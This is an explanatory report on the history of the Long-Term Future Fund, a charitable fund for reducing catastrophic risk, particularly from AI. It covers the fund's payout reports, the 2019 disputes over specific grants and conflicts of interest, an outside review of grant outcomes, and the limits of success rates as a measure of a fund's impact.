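# The Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports since 2018 and how its grants turned out

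## The fund and its payout reports from 2018 to today

The Long-Term Future Fund was a charitable fund that pooled donations and made mostly small grants to people and projects working to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, above all from artificial intelligence. It was one of several funds within EA Funds, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) opened to the public in February 2017. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, reported that the Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, totaling just under $35 million. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026.

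Donors gave through EA Funds and let the fund's managers choose the grants. Occasional large gifts changed the fund's budget considerably. Early in 2019, an unexpected donation of about $715,000 led the managers to reopen applications for two weeks, according to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019). In 2021, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $675,000 through another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy, a far larger funder in the same field, also supported EA Funds and shared staff with it for years.

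From late 2018, a committee of fund managers chose the grants. They voted independently, argued towards a consensus and sent CEA a list of recommendations. CEA, the fund's legal host, then carried out due diligence to check that each grant was lawful, charitable and practicable, and it could refuse grants. When Habryka (2019), in *Long-Term Future Fund*, posted the spring 2019 grants on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, he warned that they all still awaited this check. Most of the managers had other jobs. Caleb Parikh, the fund's last head, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (calebp, 2026) that the fund was designed to rely on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations, and only a minority of it on grants.

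A payout report is the fund's public account of the grants from one round or period. It usually opens with the total, lists each recipient with the sum and a one-sentence description of the project, and then gives the reasons for the grants. The manager most in favor of a grant normally wrote the passage explaining it, called the write-up, and its length depended on how much time that manager had. Write-ups are limited as evidence because managers were mostly making the case for the grant, though some also recorded their doubts, and because they were writing before the grant had any results to judge.

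### One manager, 2017–2018

Nick Beckstead, whose main job was recommending grants at Open Philanthropy, managed the fund alone for its first year and a half. EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017) records the first payout, $14,838 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a new group offering administrative help to researchers on existential risk. The group's founder had asked for $50,000. The fund made no more payouts for over a year, and by April 2018 it still held $348,167, about 95% of what it had taken in.

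That month Beckstead posted an update saying he was some months behind an unpublished schedule and would spend all the fund's money by July. After that he expected to make grants about once a year, largely to organisations he already knew. He would not review unsolicited proposals for small new projects because he had no time to vet them properly. He worried less about wasting money than that a poorly vetted project might represent an important idea badly, or continue after it had failed and keep a better one from taking its place. He referred small applicants to EA Grants, a separate CEA programme, which was not taking applications in July.

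In *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (23 July 2018), Gaensbauer compared the update with what donors had been led to expect. The fund's balance had passed $1 million by then. CEA staff had twice promised fuller information, once within a couple of weeks, but had not provided it. CEA also advertised the fund as likely to back newer organisations, while its manager planned to do roughly the opposite. Gaensbauer's most telling point was that Open Philanthropy officers with the same competing duties ran the animal welfare and global health funds, yet made grants and answered donors every few months, so workload alone could not explain the silence. He asked people to stop giving to Beckstead's two funds (the other supported the effective altruism community itself) until someone produced a plan.

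Beckstead replied the same day that he had just recommended grants that would use up all the money. He said he had made few before because he could make most of the grants he wanted through Open Philanthropy, where the sums were larger, and that the balance had grown through a rush of cryptocurrency donations. He agreed that a manager with more time would probably be preferable and said this was under consideration. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Funds* (2018) later dated the start of the search for successors to late May, two months before the complaint. The criticism therefore did not cause the change, but donors could not have known that a change was coming, and that was much of what Gaensbauer objected to.

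The final grants went out in August: $488,994 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on AI alignment; $174,021 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills; $162,537 to CEA, the fund's host; and $91,450 to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The total was $917,002, more than the later committee paid out in any one round before 2021. Beckstead (2018) explained the grants in about a page in *July 2018*, using the same text for both of his funds. He set the amounts roughly in proportion to staff numbers and referred readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups for his opinion of each organisation. He suggested that the organisations spend the money on saving their employees' time, for example with better electronics or childcare, because he thought money constrained their work much less than it used to. Donors who had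 hoped to seed something new had instead funded four established groups.

### The committee and the run of reports

EA Funds then named a committee of five: Matt Fallshaw as chair, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu, with Beckstead and Jonas Vollmer as advisers. They rushed their first round to finish before the end-of-year giving season. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) lists five grants totalling $95,500, out of about $120,000 available, with a paragraph of reasons for each. MIRI and Ought, a non-profit working on practical alignment, received one each. The other three paid for a summer school on AI safety, an informal meeting of AI researchers beside a major conference, and a forecasting community. The managers had seen about $250,000 worth of small projects they would have liked to fund, and they guessed that the fund could comfortably give away $2 million a year.

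The committee's direction had changed along with its members. In a discussion under the November 2019 report, Habryka argued that larger funders concentrated on organisations, which left small and early projects short of money. He thought the fund should support a project until it had enough to show for a bigger funder to judge it. A commenter objected that several mid-sized organisations were also struggling, receiving sporadic one-off grants without knowing what funding would follow. Habryka did not rule out longer support for groups of two to six people, but said the fund had so far found few such opportunities that excited him.

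The main payout figures up to April 2023 are these:

| Round or period (payout date, where given) | Money | Grants | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 (21 March 2017) | $14,838 | 1 | Beckstead |
| July 2018 (15 August 2018) | $917,002 | 4 | Beckstead |
| November 2018 (30 November 2018) | $95,500 | 5 | Fallshaw's committee |
| April 2019 (21 March 2019) | $875,150 paid; $923,150 recommended | 21 paid | Habryka, Toner, Wage, Zhu |
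| August 2019 (31 August 2019) | $415,697 on the fund's page; $439,197 on the EA Forum | 13 | Wage's committee, including Habryka, Toner, Zhu |
| November 2019 | $471,000 | 15 | Habryka |
| April 2020 (15 April 2020) | $488,350 stated; $552,900 by adding up the list | 12 | Gleave, Habryka, Toner, Vollmer, Wage |
| November 2020 | up to $355,000, plus up to $150,000 outside the round | 10, plus 1 | the committee |
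| May 2021 (2 April 2021) | $1,650,795 | 27 | Bergal's committee |
| July 2021 (July 2021) | $982,469 | 18 | Bergal, Gleave, Habryka, Hubinger, Rodriguez |
| Late 2021 | $2,081,577 | 34 | Bergal's committee |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | $12.16 million | 327 | Bergal and others |

Several of these totals do not match. The $48,000 difference in April 2019 comes from two recommended grants that the fund never paid. The difference in August 2019 is $23,500. EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) lists three recommendations that the fund did not pay: $150,000 to CFAR, $10,000 to a researcher who found another project, and an undisclosed sum to someone who took money from elsewhere. Neither known sum equals the difference, and the report does not explain it. For November 2019, the fifteen listed grants add up to $468,000. A reader had noticed that one grant appeared as $23,000 in one place and $20,000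 in another; the list now has the smaller figure, but the total is unchanged. The largest difference, $64,550, is in April 2020, and EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020) contains nothing that explains it.

The grant rounds reported for 2020 also fall short of the year's total spending. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) puts that total at $1.4 million, but the April and November rounds come to a little over $1 million at most, so between $340,000 and $410,000 went to grants outside both rounds. A total taken from the top of a report may therefore be off by a tenth or more, and it is safer to add up the individual grants. Nothing here suggests that money went missing.

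Acceptance rates can be calculated for two periods. In November 2018, the fund accepted three of more than 50 applications from small projects, or under 6%. From January 2022 to April 2023, it made 327 grants from about 1,190 applications, a little over a quarter. The application total is an estimate from the monthly averages in Bergal (2023) and presumably includes applications that the fund rejected at first sight. Grants had become much easier to get, though the 2018 round was hurried and the managers set aside applications they liked.

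### Shorter reasons, later reports

Habryka's long explanations in the two big 2019 reports were the most detailed public reasoning the fund ever offered, but they depended heavily on one part-time manager's willingness to write them, and the fund did not keep up that standard. For the November 2019 round, Habryka's *Long-Term Future Fund* gave only a paragraph or so on each grant. He attributed this to internal restructuring, fundraising and discussions about the fund's scope, and said he planned to give fuller reasons in a few weeks. He had not done so by April 2020. In that round's report he wrote that the pandemic had upset his plans, and that he had also decided to put less time into the fund because he had become less excited about what it could add at the margin. He gave himself only about a 40% chance of writing longer explanations for that round or the next one.

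The Long-Term Future Fund received three times as many applications in November 2020 as in the previous round, and twice as many good ones by the managers' own scores. The fund credited better outreach, particularly through 80,000 Hours' job board and newsletter. In March 2021, *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Jonas_ and Deere, 2021) announced a new team under Asya Bergal, with Habryka and Adam Gleave. The team's first report covered grants worth more than the fund had spent in all of 2020, and the managers expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million that year.

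Bergal, Habryka and colleagues described the fund's next report, *July 2021*, as "substantially delayed". They hoped to publish the following one, on grants through November, very soon, which suggests that *July 2021* came out around the end of the year. The report also brought two lasting changes. The fund replaced application rounds with year-round applications, so it no longer had closing dates that forced it to report, and it made public reports optional for grantees.

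The second change is the core of the fund's public reporting policy. Several people had told the managers that they were not applying because they did not want a public report. Some feared it would hurt their job prospects. Others might be seeking help with their mental health and want to keep that private. The fund wanted to be the default place for individuals to apply, and it judged that funding more people was worth some loss of transparency. That is a fair argument for a funder of individuals, whose names stay searchable for years, but it makes the grants harder to assess, because the people who prefer not to appear are unlikely to be a random sample. In the report for January 2022 to April 2023, 52 grantees, about one in six, asked for anonymity. They received $1.41 million, or 12% of the money, so their grants were smaller on average than the rest.

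That report covers 327 grants made over sixteen months. Someone who received a grant in January 2022 waited more than a year for the fund to describe it publicly, and many grants got only a short entry. The fund had made 49 grants in all of 2019, but now it was making about 20 a month, at much the same average size. That was too many for anyone to write about each one as Habryka had written about his share of 21.

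### The shortage of 2023

By then the fund was running short of money. Applications had climbed from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while the money available to projects of this kind had shrunk. Bergal reported that at the end of 2022 the fund had raised the minimum score a proposal needed to get funded. She added that the new minimum would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year, if the managers' scores were consistent over time.

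Raising the bar for grants did not close the gap, so the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) temporarily put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared it. In the comments under the report, a reader asked whether the fund had told the affected applicants. The reader had just spoken to an applicant who had never heard of the measure and suspected that it explained why they had not heard from the fund. Another applicant then commented that they had applied at the end of April and emailed twice in four months without receiving a decision or a reply. A representative of the fund apologised for the delay and for missing the emails.

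Bergal's introduction gave a median response time of 29 days. That is consistent with this applicant's long wait, because a median reveals little about the slowest cases and the application came in just as the period she was measuring ended. But months without an answer can do as much harm as a rejection to someone deciding whether to turn down a job.

That year, EA Funds announced that it and Open Philanthropy would separate more clearly, and that Open Philanthropy would provide matching money as part of the arrangement. Bergal, who had joined Open Philanthropy's staff, was to step down as chair. The arrangement addressed the problem that donors had been giving to a supposedly independent fund whose chair worked for the largest funder in the field, much as they had under Beckstead.

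### Closure

On 11 August 2026, the date given in EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026), Parikh announced that the managers were stepping back and that the fund would close. It no longer accepts applications or donations. Speaking for himself, he gave several reasons. Other funders now ran large programmes of small grants in AI safety, which had hardly existed in 2017. The managers had other work that they thought more valuable, and he had grown tired of the approval process. The grants he was most excited about were often awkward for CEA, the fund's host, such as grants to individuals, to for-profit companies or for work close to policy. He found himself adjusting what he would consider to what CEA could handle. He thought CEA's caution reasonable but did not want to accept that trade-off. Due diligence had therefore evidently shaped the fund's record by influencing which grants a manager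 considered, as well as by stopping a few at the end.

The fund had about $3.7 million left. A quarter of that, about $0.9 million, goes to the Transformative AI Fund, a successor within EA Funds that Lowe Lundin runs full-time with Parikh as an adviser. The outgoing managers kept control of the other $2.8 million, for existing applicants and for projects on Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka started where several funders share evaluators and split the cost of grants they all want to make. Lightcone waived its usual fees on the fund's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter replied that the bigger problem was that, in such a small field, many of the recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

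Parikh decided not to give the new team the fund's name because he thought that the track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and that a different team had not earned it. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* also treats the two funds separately. The charity, which advises donors, evaluated the old fund in 2023 and relied on it for recommendations, but does not extend that conclusion to the new one.

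The last known payout report covers May 2023 to March 2024, and none appears to have followed for the more than two years of grants since. The reports up to April 2023 account for about 490 grants and $21 million. Subtracting these from Lundin's lifetime totals leaves over 300 grants and roughly $14 million for the later period. The final report covers only the first eleven months of that period. For the rest, readers have the fund's public grants database but no published set of reasons. Lundin has promised quarterly reports from the new fund, which will include representative write-ups and count private grants in the totals, and said to expect the first before the end of 2026.

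## The 2019 reports and the dispute over them

The new committee had completed only one hurried grant round when the large gift of early 2019 arrived. The managers received nearly 100 applications and recommended 23. In the comments under the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report, a reader asked how they had chosen, and Oliver Habryka described the procedure.

The five managers and their two advisers each scored applications from −5 to +5 in a shared spreadsheet, working mostly alone and abstaining where they had a conflict of interest. The managers then held several video calls to discuss every application that had at least one supporter. Between calls, they spoke to some applicants, contacted references and discussed deeper disagreements in pairs, such as whether certain approaches could work at all. Many scores changed, and by the end almost every grant had at least two fairly strong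 supporters and a combined score above 3.

Some managers were unhappy with this because adding up scores puts a proposal that everyone finds vaguely good ahead of one that a single manager finds excellent. That works badly for hits-based giving, in which a funder backs many risky projects and expects a few large successes to make up for the failures. So in the second half of the month-long review, the managers tried another method. Each manager proposed grants for 15% of the budget and for 45% of it. The fund would make the grants in each 15% share largely at that manager's discretion, unless a colleague vetoed them, and then add grants from the 45% shares until the money ran out. If the budget was close to the $923,150 finally recommended, 15% came to about $138,000, enough for four typical grants to individuals. The five discretionary shares together could have used up three quarters of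 the money.

The managers adopted this second method, but according to Habryka it only added one grant and removed another. The similar results are weaker evidence that the list was sound than they may seem, because the same people applied both methods to the same applications and had spent weeks persuading one another before trying the second.

### Reasons and doubts in public

Three of the managers explained eight of the grants, mostly in a few sentences. Matt Wage justified a $40,000 grant to Shahar Avin, who studies AI strategy through role-playing exercises, by saying that the fund thought well of Avin's past work and that several people it trusted had recommended him. Habryka wrote up the other fifteen. He said he could have given arguments for some of them that were easier to defend in public, but had tried to set out what had actually persuaded him, along with his biggest hesitations,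 so that others could understand his future decisions.

The reports were unusually frank for a funder. Metaculus, a forecasting site, had asked for $150,000. Habryka recommended $70,000 because nobody worked on the site full time and he expected it to struggle until somebody did. He recommended $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow but admitted that he knew of no major insights or unusually talented people from that community. He blamed much of this on the language barrier. He was least confident about $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis to study machine learning, and wrote that if he had had even a little more time, he would probably have spent it talking to Lummis.

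Habryka also offered to explain rejections in the comments to any applicant who asked. He had told the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group, that he was unsure whom its work was meant to reach. Seth Baum replied at length for the institute, naming the papers it had written for different audiences. Habryka then pointed out that five people had voted and that he had been speaking only for himself. He had recommended the application, so it would have been more important for Baum to answer the other managers' doubts. The exchange shows the main limit of Habryka's write-ups as evidence, which is that even a completely honest one could leave out what had decided the matter for the rest of the committee.

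Publishing reasons also let people correct them. Habryka had criticised the EA Hotel, a house in Blackpool that gave free lodging to people working on effective altruism projects, for seeking press coverage too eagerly. The applicant replied that *The Economist* had approached the hotel and gone ahead even though he asked for more time. Habryka then marked his own criticism as mostly false. If he had kept the criticism private, it might have counted against the hotel in the next round too.

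### The olympiad books

The most disputed recommendation was $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give away copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long work of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In it, Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. Organisers had agreed to hand it out as a prize at two mathematics competitions for school students, the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (Kyiv, 2019, about 200 participants) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (Saint Petersburg, 2020, about 450). The grant came to $43 for each of 650 sets. Yagudin called this an upper limit and expected to pay $34 to $40 for each of the four-volume hardback sets for Kyiv.

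Habryka divided the case into three questions: what effect reading the book has on people, whether olympiad participants are a good group to give it to, and whether the team could carry out the plan.

He reported that a substantial number of the top people in his community had come to it through the novel and credited the book with much of their approach to their work. They included some of that round's grantees and some of the people choosing the grants. He thought the book taught readers to form, test and discard hypotheses by showing a character doing so and by letting readers work out the plot in advance with the same methods. But his evidence came from people the book had already won over. He said hundreds of thousands had read it, and he had no figures for its effect on the rest.

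Habryka supported the choice of readers, arguing that olympiads select strongly for intelligence and that the participants are young enough to change their plans. He had also met similar students at SPARC, a summer programme, and found them altruistic and ambitious. He thought that adults should respect minors' autonomy when trying to influence them, and he relied on the olympiads' experience of safeguarding.

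He did not know Yagudin, had little information about his colleagues and had no strong endorsement of them. He called this the weakest link in the argument. He was reassured because they were working with SPARC and with the group that had printed the novel in Russian, and because he thought failure would do little harm.

A commenter called Morgan made the fullest case against the grant. Morgan wrote that effective altruism promises evidence and careful analysis, and that this grant had neither. Introductory books such as *Doing Good Better* would be a cheaper and more relevant way to draw students into the movement, Morgan argued, and a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would cost nothing. If the grant was meant to teach reasoning, Morgan thought these students needed it less than almost anyone. Morgan also objected that EA Funds presented itself to newcomers as a way to maximise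 the effect of their donations when it was making risky bets.

Yagudin answered that he had promised the organisers nothing and had only asked whether they would like the books if a sponsor came forward. Some of them had read the novel, and he doubted that they would have accepted any other book. Habryka replied that he wanted to help the students think better, not to recruit them, and that it would be wrong to press school students to join a movement. He argued that even olympiad winners lack skills that the book teaches. As for evidence, he thought that grantmakers should fund whatever they believe will work best, even if their reasons are hard to communicate. He expected his case to make sense to someone familiar with this kind of work, but not necessarily to convince a complete outsider.

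In his reply, Habryka addressed the cheaper books but not the demand for evidence. Much of the evidence he had offered was about people joining the community, but he was now defending the aim of better thinking, and for that he relied mainly on his own judgement and his experience teaching at SPARC events. Neither side had data on whether students who receive the novel read it or what happens to them afterwards. Some readers suggested handing out only the opening chapters, which would have been cheaper and less intimidating. Habryka thought that a good first impression on a top competitor was easily worth $50, and that a complete set made a much better impression.

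Other readers worried that students who disliked fan fiction or thought the novel badly written might think less of effective altruism. Habryka considered this unlikely because the books would carry no significant sign of the movement and many participants already knew of the novel. One commenter thought the risk came from the report itself, and that the fund should make such a grant privately or not at all. An anonymous critic soon described the grant as "$28,000 to print hardback copies of fanfiction", so the worry had some basis. But if the fund had made the grant privately, donors could not have judged it. Habryka said that he would keep arguing for early-stage projects that might look odd, and that donors should know this about him.

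### The Lee grant and what the fund paid

Lauren Lee, a former instructor at CFAR, asked for $20,000 to work on preventing burnout and raising productivity in the movement. Habryka did not know her well enough to judge the quality of her work and relied on good reports from people he trusted. Lee proposed several measures of her results, including improvements reported by the people she worked with, feedback from workshops, talks and writing, and whether established organisations spent time or money on her services.

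One reader liked the round as a whole but was more sceptical of this grant. They saw the value of betting on promising newcomers, but expected significantly more concrete evidence from someone with two years in the field. Another commenter thought shared lodging, as at the EA Hotel, would be a cheaper way to support people between roles. The hotel put its costs at about $7,500 per person a year.

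Habryka's conditions for a renewal partly met the first objection. He said he would want a much stronger sense that Lee's projects were producing value, and that she should aim for people to pay for her work directly. Payment is the most informative measure in the application, because an organisation that pays has to give up something else, whereas clients can report an improvement without giving up anything.

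The fund paid for neither project. The EA Funds page for the round lists both as recommended but not approved, and they account for the $48,000 gap in the round's totals. CEA found that Lee's request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, but CEA declined it as outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor who knew of the application then funded the project. Another private donor funded the books before CEA had decided on them. The page does not list the forum criticism as a reason in either case.

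These outcomes are relevant to the round's counterfactual impact, the difference its grants made compared with what would have happened without them. One commenter had calculated that 20 of the 23 recommendations, worth $673,150, were opportunities that neither individual donors nor large funders would have found. The 20 included the books and Lee's project, but also the AI Safety Camp, which CEA's own EA Grants programme had considered funding, and a forecasting project that other grantmakers already supported. Counting every small recipient as one that only the fund would have found therefore overstates what the fund added.

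### Strangers, small grants and friends

Commenters also complained more generally about who could get a grant. Habryka said that the managers had turned down some good plans because they lacked the time to assess the applicants. He thought this probably explained why so many recipients had dealt with the team before. One commenter called this understandable but very unfortunate. Another argued that the fund should appoint only managers with time to vet strangers, or else judge proposals without looking at names.

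Habryka answered that he had never interacted directly with about six of the people he had written up. He said that referrals counted, as did good judgement shown in public, for example in posts on the EA Forum or on LessWrong, the discussion site he ran. He gave some weight to the economist Tyler Cowen's recommendation of one applicant, but not much, since he did not know how freely Cowen gave recommendations. When a commenter assumed that most of the team lived around San Francisco, Habryka replied that he was the only one who did and that the managers had been chosen for their separate networks.

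He also estimated the time needed to evaluate every applicant as a stranger. He wrote that properly checking an unknown applicant takes at least five hours and often ten, and that he expected the average grant made without that work to do more harm than good. For 100 applications, he put the extra work at 250 to 500 hours, on top of about 80 hours the round already required. He suggested that rejecting half of the applications early might halve the figure. But five to ten hours for each of 100 applicants comes to 500 to 1,000 hours, so his 250 to 500 hours would already cover only half of them.

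Even so, the sum was not obviously too large. A critic replied that it was reasonable for two people to work full time for a month to distribute nearly $1 million. Another commenter had worked out from Habryka's figures that he valued CEA staff time at about $85 an hour. At that rate, 500 hours would have cost $42,500, a little under 5% of the money recommended. A third commenter proposed spending about that share on staff. Habryka argued more convincingly that few people had both a record of good judgement in this area and no other full-time job. He thought a part-time assistant might be worth hiring, but was unsure who would manage one.

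The fund also turned down some applicants for requesting less than its $10,000 minimum. Readers objected that this encouraged people to inflate their requests. Habryka defended the rule by roughly estimating that each grant cost CEA about $2,000 to process. He assumed one and a half staff, counted what they could have earned elsewhere and the tax on their salaries, and reached $252,000 a year for fewer than 100 grants. A commenter who counted their salaries and only the part of their outside earnings they might have given away arrived at $112,500. Neither figure justifies a $10,000 minimum. As another commenter argued, a $5,000 grant could bring benefits worth $50,000, so the managers could add $2,000 to the cost of each grant and check whether it was still worth making.

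Relying on people the managers knew also produced conflicts of interest. Alex Zhu wrote the case for giving $30,000 to Anand Srinivasan, with whom he had founded a software company. He mentioned the company as part of Srinivasan's experience but did not describe it as a conflict. He justified the grant by saying that the research looked promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. Habryka recommended $20,000 for Connor Flexman, but hesitated because they lived in the same group house, the grant rested mainly on his own recommendation, and he had seen no clear outside evidence of Flexman's competence. Habryka was also technically an employee of CFAR, which received the largest grant of the round, because CFAR provided operational support to LessWrong. He disclosed this in a note added to the report, where he said that he felt free to criticise the organisation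 but slightly less free to speak harshly of individuals who worked a floor away.

Readers returned to the subject after the August round, in a thread titled *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*. The answer was that managers noted a conflict in the spreadsheet and withdrew from voting, and that any member could veto a grant. Those rules limit voting, but a manager who abstains can still bring a friend to the committee's attention and argue for the grant. One participant in the thread was puzzled that the fund had chosen few of the people they would most like to fund, who wrote well about AI safety on LessWrong. Their examples included Evan Hubinger, who was a manager of the fund by 2021.

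### The argument over tone

The April report drew 242 comments, many of them grateful. One reader found it more informative than a typical report from GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its detailed research. Another disagreed with some of the decisions but thought significantly better of the fund for explaining them.

Several people feared that the reaction would end such reports. One wrote that Habryka now had to defend his write-ups against "uncharitable, and sometimes downright rude commenters", and that other managers would decide not to write similar ones. Another warned that harsh attacks would make it harder to recruit managers and might lead grantees to refuse any public discussion of their projects. They asked critics to leave out minor questions and to suggest improvements for future rounds. A potential applicant disagreed, saying that people with so much influence over the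 movement needed to hear every criticism, even unfair ones.

The pattern of complaints gives some support to those who worried about incentives. A manager who reveals a doubt gives critics more to attack than one who writes only a few sentences. The commenter who had calculated how many grants were unique also listed the four that had drawn repeated, unresolved objections, and Habryka had written up all four. Zhu's grant to his former co-founder, which had a much shorter explanation, was not on the list.

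Habryka thought readers should feel free to share their first reactions, because a criticism can be right before anyone turns it into a proposal. He later added that they should separate what they had observed from their judgement of it. He was unpaid for this work and doubted that pay would make much difference. Some time after the discussion died down, he said he was quite happy with how it had gone. He wrote at length again for the August round.

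## Outside reviews of past grants

The fund's write-ups record what managers hoped their grants would achieve. Apparently nobody publicly compared those hopes with the results for two and a half years, until *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), in which Nuño Sempere looked up what had become of the grants from November 2018 and April 2019. He was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done so.

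Sempere worked mostly alone, from brief searches of Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and contacted few people. He was aiming for 80% of the value of a full evaluation with 20% of the effort, and he partly wanted to see how much an outsider could find out this way. The idea came from Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting and was exploring with Sempere whether effective altruism projects could be evaluated more. Gooen had received a grant in the April 2019 round. Sempere left out five grants, presumably including Gooen's, because of perceived conflicts of interest, but the review still had a mild conflict because he was evaluating a fund that had supported his collaborator.

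### The verdicts

| Verdict | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | $26,667 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,667 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $47,983 |
| All reviewed | 23 | $803,650 | $34,941 |
| Left out (conflict of interest) | 5 | $195,000 | $39,000 |

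Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. Among the 17 that Sempere could rate, the share was 65%. He could find little about the other six, so the true share could be anywhere from 48%, if they all failed, to 74%, if they all succeeded. Measured in money, the range is wider, from 41% to 76%, because those six grants were more than 50% larger on average than the ones he could rate.

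In his text, however, Sempere gives "a 30 to 40% success rate" without saying how he got it. Counting only the grants that beat expectations gives 6 of the 17 rated, or 35%. Adding the five omitted grants to the total, as if none had succeeded, gives 11 of 28, or 39%. He could have meant either. In any case, the figure readers debated in the comments was lower than his table supports.

The table lists 28 grants, as many as the managers recommended in the two rounds, but the fund paid for only 26. The table's total of $998,650 is also $28,000 more than the fund paid out, which is exactly the price of the olympiad books that a private donor bought instead. Sempere seems to have counted the books, so one of his verdicts may concern a project the fund didn't pay for.

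When a reader asked whose expectations he had used, Sempere said he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose given in its write-up, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. He would have preferred to compare grants by good done per dollar but thought it impractical. His method is fair to the grantees, but a modest workshop that took place can score higher than an ambitious research project that got halfway. The scores also depend on how much the fund manager had promised.

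Sempere was at first inclined to count the six grants in the "very little information" group as failures. When he followed up on some of them, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Treating all six as failures would therefore be too harsh, though research that a determined searcher cannot find has probably not influenced many people.

### Two published examples

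Sempere kept his verdicts on individual grants private. He expected some grantees to find them unfair or stressful, and he thought a mistaken verdict would do disproportionate harm to the grantee. He believed that most of the people whose projects failed had taken reasonable risks in good faith. He showed the full document to some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful, and he asked forum readers whether he should publish it. One 2019 grantee agreed in the comments to have their own evaluation made public. Only a small circle of people can check 21 of the 23 verdicts.

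Sempere published the other two as samples. Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI alignment, received $39,000. His videos were getting about 20,000 views each at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000, for a total of about 960,000. If the fund gave him the same sum each year, as Sempere assumed, the cost was roughly 8 cents a view (Sempere put it at 7). Miles also received about $12,000 a year from Patreon supporters and presumably some advertising income, so the views were not due to the fund alone, but Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected.

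The channel grew, but the figures don't measure how much of the growth came from the grant, since a channel on a subject of rising interest might have grown anyway. Sempere wrote that what mattered most was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, and he had no measure of that.

The second sampled grant was $50,000 for Kocherga, the community centre in Moscow run by Vyacheslav Matyuhin. Sempere does not read Russian and relied largely on Matyuhin's own account. According to Matyuhin, the grant kept the centre going until 2020, when it became financially independent. It then moved its activities online, with 8 to 12 events and 100 to 120 registrations a week, and ran some paid courses. Sempere judged the grant "as successful as expected", though he thought the case for the centre's impact was much the same as three years earlier. Oliver Habryka had hesitated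 because Kocherga had not produced notable insights or people. The review reports none, so "as expected" here means that the centre stayed open and active.

Sempere drew few general lessons. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to have done significantly better, which suggested to him a path where people start something unpaid, prove they can do it and then get funding. He noted that this path has drawbacks. An obvious one is that it favours people who can afford to work for nothing. In the comments he added that individuals had done better than organisations, of which there were few, and that grants for conferences and workshops had generally delivered. Researchers with well-defined plans had also done better, but he admitted that he might be calling a plan vague because it had failed. Gooen had read the private version and said that few of the results surprised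 him. He thought anyone who followed the two forums closely could have guessed most of them from the list of names.

Those two rounds account for about 3% of all the fund's grants and about 3% of the money. Commenters pointed out that the fund of 2021 already differed a good deal from the one Sempere had reviewed. The head of EA Funds at the time welcomed the review and suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that got enough upvotes on the forum, whatever it concluded. No outsider appears to have done a similar review of a later round.

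### What a success rate can show

Sempere found the outcome intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One commenter instead felt at first that results this positive meant the fund was being too cautious, but was not sure they would still think so after another hour's thought.

The two of them then tried to work out when a lower success rate should count as good news. Sempere imagined a manager drawing grants from a bag of sure things, golden tickets and duds. Failures are encouraging only if the sure things are worth much less than the average of the golden tickets and duds together, because failures then suggest that the manager is drawing from the more valuable group. He doubted that real grants are much like lottery tickets. He gave the example of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, whose work could plausibly have small,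 medium or very large effects. If such a group failed repeatedly, he would think less of it.

The commenter agreed about GovAI but worried about how managers choose. If value is heavy-tailed, with a few projects accounting for most of the total, managers who prefer projects that look typical and safe may systematically miss those few. In theory, their choices could then be worth less than a random draw from all the applications, though the commenter did not believe this was true of the Long-Term Future Fund.

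In such conditions, a count of successes is a poor measure of how much good a fund has done, as an invented example shows. Funds A and B each make 20 grants. Fifteen of Fund A's grants succeed and produce 2 units of value each, for a total of 30. Sixteen of Fund B's grants produce nothing, three produce 2 units each and one produces 200, for a total of 206. Fund B has done almost seven times as much good as Fund A, with a success rate of 20% against Fund A's 75%. If a reviewer could not find out what happened to Fund B's best grant and filed it under "very little information", Fund B's visible total would drop to 6 and the fund would look like a failure.

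Luck makes the problem worse. If projects of the kind Fund B supports produce a 200-unit success only once in 40 tries, a batch of 20 will contain none about 60% of the time. A good fund would therefore usually look bad after one or two rounds, and a reviewer would need hundreds of grants to tell it from a fund that had chosen badly. A low success rate isn't evidence of skill either, because a fund that backed 20 hopeless projects would also have one.

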